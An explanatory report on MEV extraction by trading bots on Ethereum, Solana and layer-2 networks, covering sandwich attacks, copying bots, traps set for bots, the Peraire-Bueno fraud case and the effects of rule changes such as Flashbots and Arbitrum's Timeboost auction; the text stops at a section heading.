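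Sandwich attacks brought in about $12.8 million of the profit that Torres and colleagues found. Copying brought in about $4.6 million, and one attacker took $4.2 million of that. Attackers who filled up blocks targeted lotteries in which the last person to buy a ticket wins. The attacker bought a ticket and then flooded the network with useless transactions so that nobody else could buy one. Of the 50 attempts, 37 failed, but one made about $791,000.

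Qin and colleagues also estimated how much bots could have earned by copying other users' transactions. They re-ran 883 million past transactions with a new sender's address and found that copying about 188,000 of them would have been profitable, for a total of $35.4 million. Nearly three-quarters of that potential profit came from three transactions that apparently exploited a faulty contract.

Solana now has by far the largest measured sandwich profits. Heimbach and colleagues counted about 20,700 sandwiches a day there from October 2025 to June 2026, even though Solana has no public mempool. Traders' orders go straight to the validators next in line to produce blocks, which should limit what attackers can see. The median profit was $3.22 before fees, but a few large attacks pulled the average up to about $14. On other blockchains, they found 38,567 sandwiches on Tron, 1,889 on Base, and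 none by persistent attackers on Arbitrum or Monad.

All these figures are attackers' profits. A sandwich attacker cannot gain more than the victim loses, so the victims on Solana probably lost at least $383 million. They also lost money in the attacks on which the bot made a loss, about 12 per cent of all attacks.

On Ethereum, by contrast, sandwich attacks have declined. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* reports an average of more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024. Heimbach and colleagues, using stricter rules, found that attacks on public orders averaged about 1,600 a day over the three years they studied and fell sharply from late 2024. Fewer orders are now exposed, since the share of trades that pass through the public mempool fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to below 20 per cent in mid-2026.

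Private orders on Ethereum are not completely safe, but attacks on them are rarer and less precise. In these attacks, a median of 58 other transactions come between the bot's purchase and the victim's, whereas in attacks on public orders the bot's trades are usually right next to the victim's. The gap suggests that the attacker knew roughly what was coming but not exactly where it would land. The $0.6 million total is conservative because it covers seven bots that specialise in attacking private orders and leaves out others that attack them only some of the time.

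In the same period, arbitrage with centralised exchanges earned $233.8 million on Ethereum, far more than the measured attacks on private orders. It came from $241.7 billion of trading, so traders earned about 10 cents for every $100. Wen and colleagues write that searchers, builders and validators capture billions of dollars a year on Ethereum. Every measurement in the table is far below that, but none covers every kind of extraction.

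### Who pays

Ordinary traders lose money to sandwich attacks, and some are far more exposed than others. On Solana, many people trade through apps that specialise in new and thinly traded tokens. One of them, Axiom, has accounted for more than 37 per cent of sandwich victims since spring 2025, and its users' share of victims was at least 13 times their share of trades. Part of this excess comes from how Heimbach and colleagues count victims. More than a third of Solana sandwiches enclose several trades, and the researchers count each trade as a victim even though the bot may have targeted only one. When they kept only sandwiches with a single victim, Axiom's excess fell by about half. The data cannot show whether orders leak from the app or its users tend to trade in small pools, where attacks are more profitable.

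Some victims are also bots. In early 2025, three wallets on Base bought a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times, spending a similar amount of ETH each time. Base keeps pending orders hidden, but another bot evidently worked out the schedule and bought a block or two ahead. In one round it turned 0.000688 ETH into 0.000726, a gain of about ten cents. About half of its attempts made money, and the campaign earned $206 before fees. The sums are trivial, but the case shows that an agent with a regular routine can be exploited even when its pending orders are hidden.

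Arbitrage profits often come from liquidity providers, who deposit the assets in a pool and earn its fees. Take the earlier pool with 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH, and suppose the price of ETH elsewhere jumps from 2,000 to 2,205 USDC. A bot pays the pool 100,000 USDC for 47.62 ETH, which raises the pool's price to 2,205, and sells the ETH elsewhere for 105,000. The pool's assets are now worth 4,200,000 USDC. They would have been worth 4,205,000 if nobody had traded, so the providers lost the 5,000 USDC that the bot gained. A 0.3 per cent fee would return only about 300 USDC to them.

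Researchers call this cost loss-versus-rebalancing, a term that *MEV Capture Through Time-Advantaged Arbitrage* (2024) traces to earlier work on arbitrage between pools and outside exchanges. But when a large purchase pushes the pool's price above the outside price, the arbitrage profit comes from the buyer, who paid the higher price, rather than from liquidity providers.

Borrowers pay for liquidations through the discount on their collateral. With a 5 per cent discount, for example, someone who repays $9,500 of a borrower's debt receives collateral worth $10,000. Liquidations cluster in price crashes, and Qin and colleagues found surges in March 2020 and May 2021.

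Rival bots lose money too. About 10 per cent of the sandwiches that Torres and colleagues found lost money, $1.1 million in total. In more than 5,700 cases, at least two attackers targeted the same victim. Interference from other trades also helps explain failures in the newer data. On Ethereum, another trade in the same pool came between the bot's purchase and sale in 96 per cent of the unprofitable attacks on private orders, compared with 22 per cent of the profitable ones.

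### Who keeps the money

Searchers sometimes hand over less than the 90 per cent or more that ESMA describes as common. The 19 searchers in the exchange arbitrage that Wu and colleagues measured paid builders about $144 million, or 61 per cent of their revenue, and kept about $90 million. Sandwich bots on Solana paid 10 per cent in fees, while those that attacked private orders on Ethereum paid 59 per cent.

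The number of competitors explains at least some of this variation. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, after other computers have seen the private orders inside it. Some of those orders then appear in the public mempool, where any bot can find them, while others remain visible only to the few searchers who study discarded blocks. Heimbach and colleagues compared sandwich attacks on the two groups. Fees took 76 per cent of the profit from attacks on the public orders and 11 per cent from attacks on the others. The median attack earned one cent in the first group and $37 in the second. The comparison covers only 1,178 attacks, but auction theory predicts this difference when more bidders compete for the same prize.

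Builders pass much of the money they receive on to validators. Over the 19 months that Wu and colleagues studied, the three leading builders paid validators about $826 million for the right to fill blocks and kept about $169 million. Those sums include ordinary users' fees and all other income, so only part of them comes from extraction.

Some searchers and builders also belong to the same business. The trading firms Wintermute and SCP each had their own builder, and paid it nearly 90 per cent of their arbitrage revenue from the blocks it built. These payments stay within the business, and the builder can use them to bid more for the block. Independent searchers that spread their trades among several builders generally kept a larger share, with median margins of about 30 to 70 per cent. One small searcher sent all its trades to a single builder, Titan, and paid Titan more than the trades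 earned. That would make little sense unless some of the money came back in a way the ledger doesn't record.

A handful of firms dominate exchange arbitrage. *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (2024) attributes more than 80 per cent of the volume between September 2022 and October 2023 to eleven searchers. In the later data, three searchers earned 73 per cent of the revenue overall and about 90 per cent by early 2025. The third, which Wu and colleagues call Kayle, was little known until mid-2024 and grew while sending most of its trades to Titan. When Kayle sent more of its trading through Titan, Titan tended to win more blocks the next day, and the reverse was also true. The researchers infer an exclusive deal between the two, although the correlation does not prove one.

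Sandwich attacks are also concentrated among a few operators, but this can be hard to see because one operator can use many addresses. The seven bots that specialised in private Ethereum orders worked mostly one after another, ran similar code and traced back to the same wallet, so a single operator probably controlled them all. On Tron, twelve bots belonged to about four operators. Nine of the bots received their first funds from the same wallet, and no two of those nine attacked the same pool. For Solana, Heimbach and colleagues listed 8,631 bots but did not group them by owner, so far fewer people could be behind them.

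### Which extraction does harm

Few people defend sandwich attacks on economic grounds. The bot adds nothing to the trade, and the pool's price ends up close to where the victim's purchase alone would have taken it. Torres and colleagues point out that liquidity providers collect fees on the attacker's trades, and that miners had earned more than $300,000 from attackers by late 2020. The money for both comes from the victims.

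Arbitrage is easier to defend. *A Large Scale Study of the Ethereum Arbitrage Ecosystem* (McLaughlin, Kruegel and Vigna, 2023) treats it as a normal part of markets that moves assets from where they are abundant to where they are scarce. Without it, a pool would keep quoting 2,000 USDC for ETH after the price elsewhere had risen to 2,205, and anyone who sold ETH to the pool would get a bad price. The dispute is over how much this service should cost. Liquidity providers would be better off if the bots returned more of the 5,000 USDC. The bots compete to correct the price a fraction of a second sooner, and the public gains little from that extra speed.

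Liquidation protects lenders, who would bear the loss if nobody repaid a failing loan before its collateral fell below the value of the debt. Here too, much of the competition is over who collects the reward. In about three-quarters of the liquidations that Qin and colleagues examined, the loan could already have been liquidated in the previous block, and the winner had to act before rivals.

The case for liquidation also depends on the lending platform having the right price. Platforms use price oracles, which supply market prices to smart contracts, and a false price can make a healthy loan look unsafe. McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that manipulating these oracles may cost less than people had expected.

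Even useful trades can do harm if the profit is large enough to tempt block producers to rewrite recent blocks. The largest single extraction Qin and colleagues found was worth $4.1 million, more than 600 times the block reward. Useful trades can also concentrate the market. Wu and colleagues argue that exclusive deals between searchers and builders make it harder for newcomers to enter either business.

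Policy on MEV is unsettled. According to Wen and colleagues, the Ethereum community has preferred to make extraction efficient and transparent rather than try to eliminate it. In Europe, the markets regulator ESMA consulted on rules under MiCA, the EU's crypto law, that appeared to make MEV a form of market abuse that crypto companies would have to report, according to Ledger Insights' *Does the EU's MiCA law ban MEV crypto transactions?* Paradigm, an investment firm with a stake in the industry, objected to how the proposal characterised MEV. In a later factsheet, ESMA and the EU's banking regulator, EBA, took a milder line and called for more thought about how to reduce MEV's side effects (EBA and ESMA, 2025). A rule that treated all MEV alike would penalise the arbitrage that keeps prices accurate as well as sandwich attacks.

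### Gaps in the public record

The ledger records completed transactions but not the route each one took. Researchers therefore decide whether an order was private by comparing the ledger with archives from computers that were recording the mempool at the time. These archives have gaps, so Heimbach and colleagues leave out orders from hours with poor coverage, which lowers their count of attacks on private orders. They also tried to match the victims to four services that show private orders to searchers, but could not match 37 per cent of the victims.

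The data also omit payments made outside the blockchain, such as rebates between searchers and builders, which could change who keeps the profit. Trades on centralised exchanges appear only as estimates. Most counts of attacks are lower bounds, because researchers used strict rules to identify attacks and covered only some exchanges and chains. The estimate for exchange arbitrage could be too high or too low, because it overstates the revenue from each trade but misses some trades.

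The records also don't show whether a bot used AI. The bots in the two early studies almost certainly ran code written by people, since that data ends in 2021, before language models could do such work. This is less certain for bots in 2025 and 2026. Wen and colleagues' bot-writing system produced five new variants of known strategies, which earned between 1.02 and 15.97 times as much as the originals when tested on past blocks.

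## Documented attacks by trading bots on one another

Case reports show how one operator responds to another better than ledger-wide totals, which mainly measure the scale of extraction. In a case report, a participant or an investigator reconstructs a single incident, usually with the help of the public ledger. This can establish that a behaviour occurs and how rivals reacted to it, but not how common it is, because people write up striking incidents and operators who lose money often keep quiet.

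### Bots that copy any profitable transaction

Most bots look for one kind of trade, but a generalised front-runner copies any pending transaction that would make money and swaps in its own address. It does not need to work out why the original is profitable.

In August 2020 Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of Paradigm lost a race to such a bot, as they recount in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*. Someone had mistakenly sent about $12,000 worth of tokens to a contract belonging to the exchange Uniswap, and the contract would release them to anyone who sent the right request. The tokens had sat there unnoticed for about eight hours. But a rescue transaction would have to pass through the mempool, where every bot could see from it how to take the money.

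With help from several engineers, the pair hid the crucial step inside contracts that only they could operate. They also split the rescue into two transactions, so that the second would fail if a bot tested it alone. Both had to be in the same block, but the service they used to submit transactions kept rejecting the second one, and under time pressure they let it go into a later block. Somebody else took the money within seconds of the second transaction reaching the mempool.

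Because bots can copy in a moment an opportunity that took skill and time to find, traders began to protect their contracts, for example by making them accept instructions only from the owner's address. A bot that only swaps addresses cannot get past that check.

In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) built a more capable copier called APE to test such protections. APE copies the trader's contract along with the transaction, and alters the copy so that the check no longer blocks it and the proceeds go to the copier. The researchers replayed 431 million Ethereum transactions from August 2021 to July 2022 and found that copying would have been profitable for about 70,000 of them, or one in 6,000. Swapping addresses would have earned $13.9 million, and APE a further $135.1 million. On BNB Smart Chain, another large blockchain, the two methods together would have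 earned $42.7 million.

These profits are hypothetical. The researchers assumed that the copier produced its own blocks, saw every pending order and could get ahead of any rival. They also replayed transactions that had gone through, so much of the total is money that real copying bots failed to take. The copies that Torres and colleagues confirmed on Ethereum up to late 2020 earned only $4.6 million.

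A live test showed that APE was fast enough to attack pending transactions. The researchers ran it on Ethereum for 26 days without submitting any of its attacks, and it found 4,045 pending transactions worth copying. It prepared an attack in 0.07 seconds on average, and had more than 99 per cent of them ready before the next block arrived.

### Beating a thief to the money

About half of the hypothetical profit on Ethereum came from 29 transactions, all connected with known attacks on smart contracts. A thief who sends an attack through the mempool exposes the method to everyone watching, so someone else can copy the attack, take the money first, and either keep or return it.

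Self-declared rescuers, who exploited a flaw to refund the victim, sent twelve of those 29 transactions. Ten of the twelve apparently went to miners through private channels. Using a private channel speeds up a rescue and stops other bots from copying it. *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (2022) goes further and concludes that copying bots make rescues impossible for anyone without private access to a miner.

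*LookAhead* (2024) reports that security systems then began to watch the mempool for thefts and front-run them. Thieves responded by using private channels themselves, which leaves would-be rescuers no visible transaction to copy.

Rescue by copying also depends on goodwill, since the same code could be used to steal the money. Qin, Livshits and colleagues suggest that a bounty could encourage block producers to return the money, but leave the details to later work.

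### Poisoned bait

In 2021 a developer named Nathan Worsley used a token called Salmonella to trap sandwich bots. It looked like any other token, but bots that bought it received only a fraction of the expected amount. Worsley placed a large order for the token in the public mempool, and bots bought ahead of him. Their sales then failed because they held too few tokens, he told CoinDesk (2021).

The token took more than 68 ETH within a few hours, according to Worsley's own account, published by DeFi-Cartel. It then took another 35 ETH. Both amounts came from bots belonging to Ethermine, a large group of miners. Worsley later discovered that the token had also taken much smaller amounts from the contracts of about 17 other bots. The gains faded within a couple of days as the bots' owners got better at spotting poisoned tokens.

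The trap worked because a sandwich bot has to resell what it buys, and its owner had assumed that any token it could buy would also be easy to sell. Checking each token takes extra work, which seems pointless until someone takes money from bots that skip it. Worsley saw nothing wrong with the trap. He compared the contest to a high-stakes poker game in which the other players had sat down intending to take all his chips.

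Bots now usually simulate a sandwich first and go ahead only if it makes a profit, according to the security firm Zellic's *Your Sandwich Is My Lunch*. This defeats the original Salmonella trap but offers less protection against bait that is actually profitable.

### Flaws in the bots' own contracts

Searchers usually keep their funds and trading instructions in a smart contract, and anyone can inspect an Ethereum contract's compiled code. Many withhold the readable source code to protect their strategies, and some also scramble the compiled code. Qin, Livshits and colleagues recommended scrambling in 2023 as a quick defence against copying, but expected better analysis tools to weaken it.

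Kaihua Qin, the lead author of that study, later helped to document a drawback. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, built a program called SKANF that unscrambles a contract and looks for ways in which an outsider could make it hand over its tokens. They ran it on 6,554 closed-source bots:

- 1,046, or about 16 per cent, had a possible flaw of this kind.
- For 394, or about 6 per cent, the program produced an attack that worked on an offline copy of Ethereum. Together these attacks could have taken more than $10.6 million.

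An attacker stole 22 ETH, worth about $51,000, from a contract despite its heavily obfuscated code. The mistake that allowed the theft was well known, but the obfuscation made the contract harder to check, and an existing security tool found only part of the problem and rated it low risk.

Yang and colleagues also found 104 real attacks on bots, which took an estimated $2.76 million in total, or about $26,500 each. In these attacks, which they call phishing, an attacker lures a searcher into trading with a contract that seems harmless but uses the searcher's authority to move the bot's funds. Because the researchers examined a defined group of contracts, their figures indicate how widespread the weakness is better than any single case could. However, the figures cover only one class of flaw, and a flawed contract may hold little worth stealing.

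In the largest recent loss, an attacker used bait and a contract flaw to drain $7.5 million from JaredFromSubway.eth in June 2026. The sandwich bot's two versions had made 6.4 million transactions. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* describes how the attacker created fake tokens and let the bot earn small, genuine profits from them over 97 blocks, or about 20 minutes. During those trades, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real funds and never withdrew it. The attacker eventually used all the permissions at once.

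The bait trades were profitable, so a simulation that checked only for profit would have approved them. Those profits cost the attacker little compared with the $7.5 million at the end.

The operator sent the attacker a message through the blockchain that began "Well played". The operator asked for 2,150 ETH, about half the money, within 48 hours and threatened legal action otherwise. Other people who said the bot had taken their money asked the attacker to reimburse them. Many outlets misreported the loss as $15 million, twice the amount Protos gives, even though the ledger is public.

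### Developers' adaptation and software's adaptation

In Worsley's account, bot owners learned to avoid poisoned tokens, while the bots themselves kept applying the same rule and losing money until somebody changed their setup. JaredFromSubway's bot likewise kept taking bait for 97 blocks. A program that learned from its own results might have done no better, because every result before the last was a gain.

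Copying bots come closest to adapting on their own. APE can produce a new contract for each target in a fraction of a second, even for targets its designers never saw, but it always uses the same method. Qin, Livshits and colleagues acknowledge that a trader who knew about APE could redesign a contract to resist it. A person would then have to improve APE, because it cannot revise itself.

The speed of a response is a clue to whether people or bots are adapting. A response within seconds must come from software already in place, whereas the defences against Salmonella took days. Speed is becoming a less reliable clue now that language models can write trading bots. In none of these cases is a bot documented to have changed its own strategy after a loss.

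### The $25 million trap of April 2023

The most profitable trap took people months to prepare. Brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno acquired 16 Ethereum validators for 529.5 ETH, about $880,000, according to ForkLog. In April 2023 they used one of the validators to take about $25 million from several sandwich bots.

A sandwich bot can safely spend a large sum on an obscure token only if it is guaranteed to sell straight afterwards. It therefore submits its purchase, the victim's trade and its sale as a bundle, with an instruction to the builder to include all three in that order or none of them. This protects the bot only if the relay prevents the validator from seeing the trades early and rearranging them.

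The brothers placed eight bait orders to buy thinly traded tokens, timed for a block that their own validator would propose. The bots responded with bundles that included large purchases of the same tokens. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, which retells a CoinDesk report on the court's order, says the validator then sent the relay a signed commitment that could never have produced a valid block. The relay failed to notice and revealed the bundles' contents. The brothers then built their own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the same tokens. The bots paid an inflated price and were left with tokens that had no buyers.

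Ethereum slashed the validator's deposit for signing two blocks for the same slot, but the penalty was only about 1 ETH, then worth less than $2,000. The penalty does not rise with the profit, which in this case was more than ten thousand times as large.

### Is it fraud to break a bot's expectations?

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It was the first US criminal case about MEV. Wire fraud, the main charge, requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made to obtain money or property that could influence the person who receives the statement.

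According to DL News, the prosecutors identified two such deceptions: the bait, which appeared as a purchase and became a sale, and the invalid signature that caused the relay to reveal the block. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *When Crypto Bots Lose at Their Own Game* (2024) explains that prosecutors thought this went beyond ordinary front-running because the brothers had induced other people's bots to trade and then tampered with the transactions those bots were relying on. At trial, the prosecutor Danielle Kudla told jurors that "you can't tell a lie and deceive people to get their money", on Ethereum or anywhere else. FindLaw reports that the evidence also included web searches for "how to wash crypto".

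The defence replied that the brothers had made no promises, and their lawyer, Patrick Looby, argued that an order in the mempool has no guaranteed place in a block. The defence also said the brothers had outplayed bots that were themselves trying to exploit another trader. In an earlier motion to dismiss the case, which the law firm Steptoe has published online, the brothers argued that they had no fair notice that such conduct was a crime. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, supported them on this point in a brief to the court. It accused the government of using a prosecution to impose new rules on Ethereum developers retroactively.

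Jurors deliberated for three days in November 2025 without reaching a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November. One juror said the group had struggled to find the right legal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. Two of the three alleged victims had never come forward or been identified. Prosecutors soon asked for a new trial to start as early as February, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025).

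On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers instead, which closed the case. She had to decide whether the trial evidence could support a conviction even when read in the way most favourable to the government. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) gives her reasons:

- **The bait.** The orders did not promise the bots a place in any particular bundle, and they did execute on the blockchain less than a minute later.
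- **The signature.** The government had not shown that a validator's signature promises a valid block. It could equally mean that the validator will either propose the block or accept a penalty.
- **The bots' expectations.** What traders believe about how a system works does not become a promise made by somebody else. Clarke relied here on a 2025 ruling that overturned the wire fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had taken more than $100 million from the trading platform Mango Markets.

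The prosecution's argument about the signature was stronger than its argument about the bait, because the relay would not have revealed the block without something that passed for a commitment. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, Clarke answered that the relay never checked the false parts of the signature, so they could not have affected what it did. Exploiting the absence of a check could still be a form of deception. But the government also had to prove what the signature promised, and Ethereum has no rulebook that defines this.

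The ruling covers only the crimes charged. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral" or broke some other law, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Some crypto lawyers welcomed the decision because it rejected the idea that validators have a legal duty to behave honestly. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group, had feared that such a duty would let the government write a code of conduct for validators, according to Protos' *Code is Law*.

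Clarke contrasted the case with spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they execute. Spoofing can amount to fraud on a regulated exchange because the exchange's rules forbid it, so other traders can take an order as a genuine offer. The brothers had not agreed to comparable terms on Ethereum, and the documents shown at trial explained how the software worked but did not set rules for its users. Steptoe suggests that clear exchange rules or binding terms of use might have brought the same conduct closer to fraud.

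## How behaviour changes when the market's rules change

Blockchains have few rules about fair dealing, but they have rules for ordering trades, and several have changed those rules since 2021. Because the ledger records trades from before and after each change, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. The evidence is weaker than that from a controlled experiment, since prices, volumes and the mix of traders may change at the same time as the rule.

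### Sealed bids on Ethereum

Until early 2021, Ethereum bots bid openly for position in a block, and losing bids often ended up in the block as failed transactions. In January 2021, a group called Flashbots opened a private route to miners. Bots sent bundles of transactions, with a payment attached, to a Flashbots relay, which passed them on. Bots could still watch users' trades in the mempool, but they could no longer see each other's bids, and losing bundles were left out of the block.

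*A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) examines the Flashbots channel, which miners and searchers had to apply to join. Flashbots could permanently ban a miner who altered a searcher's bundle. Without that threat, a miner could have copied the trade and kept the whole profit. In effect, an open market now had a central enforcer, though only for one valuable channel.

Miners adopted Flashbots quickly. Those using it held about 62 per cent of Ethereum's mining power in March 2021 and almost 98 per cent in May. These shares overstate how much miners used Flashbots, because a miner counted as a user if it included at least one bundle in a month. The share of blocks that contained a bundle peaked at about 61 per cent in July.

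Sealed bids shifted profit from searchers to miners, as auction theory predicts. Searchers made 0.02 ETH per sandwich on average through Flashbots and 0.13 ETH outside it. Miners made 0.125 ETH through Flashbots and 0.048 ETH outside it. The two routes may have attracted different trades, so the bidding rule may not explain the whole gap.

Loss-making sandwich attacks became rarer. In the earlier data of Torres and colleagues, about 10 per cent lost money, compared with about 1.6 per cent of the 485,680 sent through Flashbots. Weintraub and colleagues attribute the Flashbots losses to faulty contracts.

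Failed transactions are also uncommon on Ethereum today. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) found that only 2.6 per cent of Ethereum's transactions between September 2023 and July 2025 ran a smart contract but changed nothing on the ledger apart from the fee paid. They attribute the low rate to bundling services, which test a bundle first and drop it if any part would fail.

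Ordinary users may have benefited from lower fees. Ethereum's fees dropped steeply in early April 2021, while Flashbots was spreading and before the next two network upgrades. Weintraub and colleagues conjecture that fees fell because bots had stopped bidding against everyone else for block space. Fees rose again from September, when sandwich attacks through Flashbots became less common. However, Qin and colleagues had concluded from a theoretical model that Flashbots would not relieve congestion. Crypto prices also swung widely in 2021, which affects fees regardless of Flashbots.

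Private bidding did not stop sandwich attacks. Victims' orders were still public, and private channels at this stage mainly protected attackers from one another. Of nearly 100,000 attacks between November 2021 and March 2022, about 81 per cent went through Flashbots, 13 per cent through other private channels and less than 6 per cent through the public mempool.

### Separate builders and private orders

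After validators replaced miners on Ethereum in September 2022, most validators adopted MEV-Boost and let specialist builders assemble their blocks. A validator no longer needs to be skilled at finding MEV, so a small one can earn as much from a given slot as a large one.

Block assembly remained concentrated. Two miners had produced more than 90 per cent of Flashbots blocks, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV research, treats this as a forerunner of the later concentration among builders. A builder that receives orders its rivals lack can assemble a more valuable block and bid more for the slot. It then wins more often, which gives searchers and wallets a reason to send it more orders. Searchers therefore compete on their relationships with builders as well as on their bids.

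Users have followed the bots into private channels, which probably explains part of the fall in attacks on public orders since late 2024. But users moved gradually, so there is no single date before and after which to compare attacks.

The Glamsterdam upgrade, which has no date yet on Ethereum's main network, would write this separation into the protocol. That would reduce the need to trust relays, which were the weak point in the $25 million trap of April 2023. But validators would still sell to the highest bidder, and a builder with exclusive orders could still outbid the rest.

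### Spam where nobody can see the queue

On each of the layer-2 networks Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, a single computer called the sequencer receives every order and decides its place in the queue. Other traders normally see an order only after it has executed. Base and Optimism sort orders mainly by fee, and Base settles ties by time of arrival. Arbitrum used arrival time alone until 2025.

Hiding the queue of pending transactions removes most sandwich attacks, and Capponi and Zhu cite research that found essentially none on layer-2 networks. It also changes how bots compete for arbitrage. On Ethereum, a bot can work out a profitable trade before submitting it. Because a bot on Base cannot see which trades are coming, it sends a stream of transactions that check prices as they execute and trade only if they find a profit, which most do not.

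Pahari and colleagues found that 24 per cent of transactions on Optimism and 37 per cent on Base changed nothing on the ledger. Bots looking for arbitrage or liquidations sent more than half of these on each network. The rest included phishing attempts and ordinary trades that had exceeded their slippage tolerance. Most of these arbitrage bots lost money after the cost of their failed attempts.

The failures also burden other people, because everyone who keeps a full history of the network has to store them. Base opened only in 2023, but its history takes up 9.0 terabytes, compared with 3.5 terabytes for Ethereum, which has been running for more than a decade.

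*When Priority Fails* (2025), a study of five layer-2 networks, reports that arbitrage bots rarely pay priority fees, even where fees affect the order of transactions. On the faster networks, such as Arbitrum, failed transactions cluster at the very start of blocks, which suggests that bots are racing to arrive first. On Base, failed transactions tend to come later in the block, where positions are cheaper.

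Later changes to Base's capacity and fees give a more direct test of what drives spam. In March 2024, Ethereum's Dencun upgrade made it much cheaper for layer-2 networks to post their data, and Base then raised its block capacity in steps. By June 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, spam used 184 times as much computation as at the time of the upgrade, and other activity about 11 times as much. Base then cut its target capacity from 70 million units of computation per block to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34 per cent and other activity by 24 per cent.

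In December 2025 Base introduced a minimum fee, which it raised four times by late February. Wang and colleagues compared the days after each step with an equal period before it:

| Date of step | Minimum fee (gwei per unit of computation) | Change in spam | Change in other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 18 December 2025 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 23 January 2026 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
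| 3 February 2026 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| 20 February 2026 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

At the minimum fee's last level, a transaction that uses 200,000 units of computation pays at least 0.000001 ETH, or a fifth of a cent if ETH costs $2,000. This is negligible for a single trade but adds up for a bot that sends thousands of attempts for each success. The researchers suggest that volatile prices caused the rebound in January and February by creating more arbitrage. Spam's share of computation fell from 27 per cent before the minimum fee to mostly below 10 per cent between March and June 2026.

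Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026. Over 90 days, spam fell by 23 per cent, but other activity fell by 16 per cent, so quieter trading may explain much of the drop. Spam rose again for part of February because of three new contracts, which produced 45 per cent of Arbitrum's spam that month. Two had identical code and came from the same address, so a single operator can distort a comparison over a few weeks.

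### Arbitrum's auction for a head start

On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum began selling priority through an auction called Timeboost. Every minute, bidders submit sealed bids for one minute's use of an express lane. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The money goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network. Arbitrum's designers hoped bots would bid for priority instead of racing and sending duplicate transactions.

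Capponi and Zhu tested this by comparing Arbitrum with four networks that had not changed their ordering rules, from two months before the auction launched to two months after. The other networks stand in for what would have happened on Arbitrum without the auction. Duplicates, meaning identical transactions from the same sender within two seconds, fell on Arbitrum by about 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other networks. A separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies a fall of roughly 36 to 44 per cent, depending on the controls used. Combined revenue from failed duplicates and the auction rose.

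*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) is much less favourable to Timeboost. It concludes that the auction moved spam into the express lane instead of eliminating it. In the paper's updated data, which run to April 2026, 13.8 per cent of Arbitrum's transactions failed before the auction began and 12.6 per cent afterwards, but 30 per cent of those sent through the express lane failed.

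The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. A bot that sends one copy instead of five reduces duplication, even if that copy still fails. Messias and Torres also counted all failures, including ordinary trades that missed their price. They had no comparison networks, so their before-and-after figures cannot separate the auction's effect from other changes over the period.

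Three firms won 99.74 per cent of the 494,608 auctions for access to the lane. Two of them, Wintermute and Selini Capital, are trading firms that mainly used it for arbitrage with centralised exchanges. The third, Kairos, resells access. The winners used the lane in only about 11 per cent of the blocks they had paid for, so a full minute of access was more than they needed. Exchange arbitrage made $2.54 per trade on average in the lane and $1.11 outside it. Much of this profit, as with other exchange arbitrage, comes from liquidity providers whose prices are out of date.

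### The main bidders stop competing

Kairos buys the lane for a minute and lets several customers use it, usually charging per trade. It attracted little business until 12 February 2026, when Wintermute and Selini largely stopped competing in the auction and began sending their trades through Kairos. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) reconstruct what happened next in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*. Mamageishvili works for Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum.

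For six days, Kairos won almost every round, usually with the same bid of 0.004 ETH, and typically paid little more than the minimum of 0.001 ETH. Arbitrum responded on 18 February by raising the minimum to 0.0075 ETH. In the following week, only 194 of about 10,000 rounds received a bid, and the two trading firms went back to the ordinary queue. Arbitrum restored the old minimum on 25 February.

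All three firms then bid in most rounds, but two usually bid low. Kairos won 78 per cent of rounds. Winners typically paid about 15 per cent of their bids, down from 63 per cent in early February. Payments to Arbitrum fell from 12.5 to 6.7 per cent of the profits from express-lane trades.

This looks like tacit collusion, since the two main rivals stopped bidding against each other and the seller lost revenue. Öz and colleagues call it coordination, but they did not observe any agreement. The firms may also have an innocent reason to prefer paying for each trade, because it is hard to predict what a minute of priority will be worth. If that were the main reason, new firms should have started using the lane and total profits should have risen, but the researchers found little sign of either.

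It is also unclear who gained. Between 1 February and 12 March, Kairos paid about $151,000 in the auctions and received only $8,000 in payments visible on the blockchain. Its arbitrage customers pay by private subscription, so the blockchain does not show how Kairos and these customers divided the savings.

The auction was still open to outsiders, and one of them briefly drove up the price. On 17 February an unidentified bidder began bidding 0.00397 ETH, just below Kairos's usual 0.004. Over the next day it entered about 1,300 rounds and won only 13, but its bid set the price in 1,238 rounds. The ledger shows that Kairos paid more as a result, but it doesn't show why the bidder did this.

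Öz and colleagues propose a minimum price that rises and falls with market volatility. Their formula, applied to past bids, would have recovered at least 80 per cent of the sum of the winning bids. But those bidders were responding to a fixed minimum, and when Arbitrum raised it in February, most of them stopped bidding.

### Solana without a public queue

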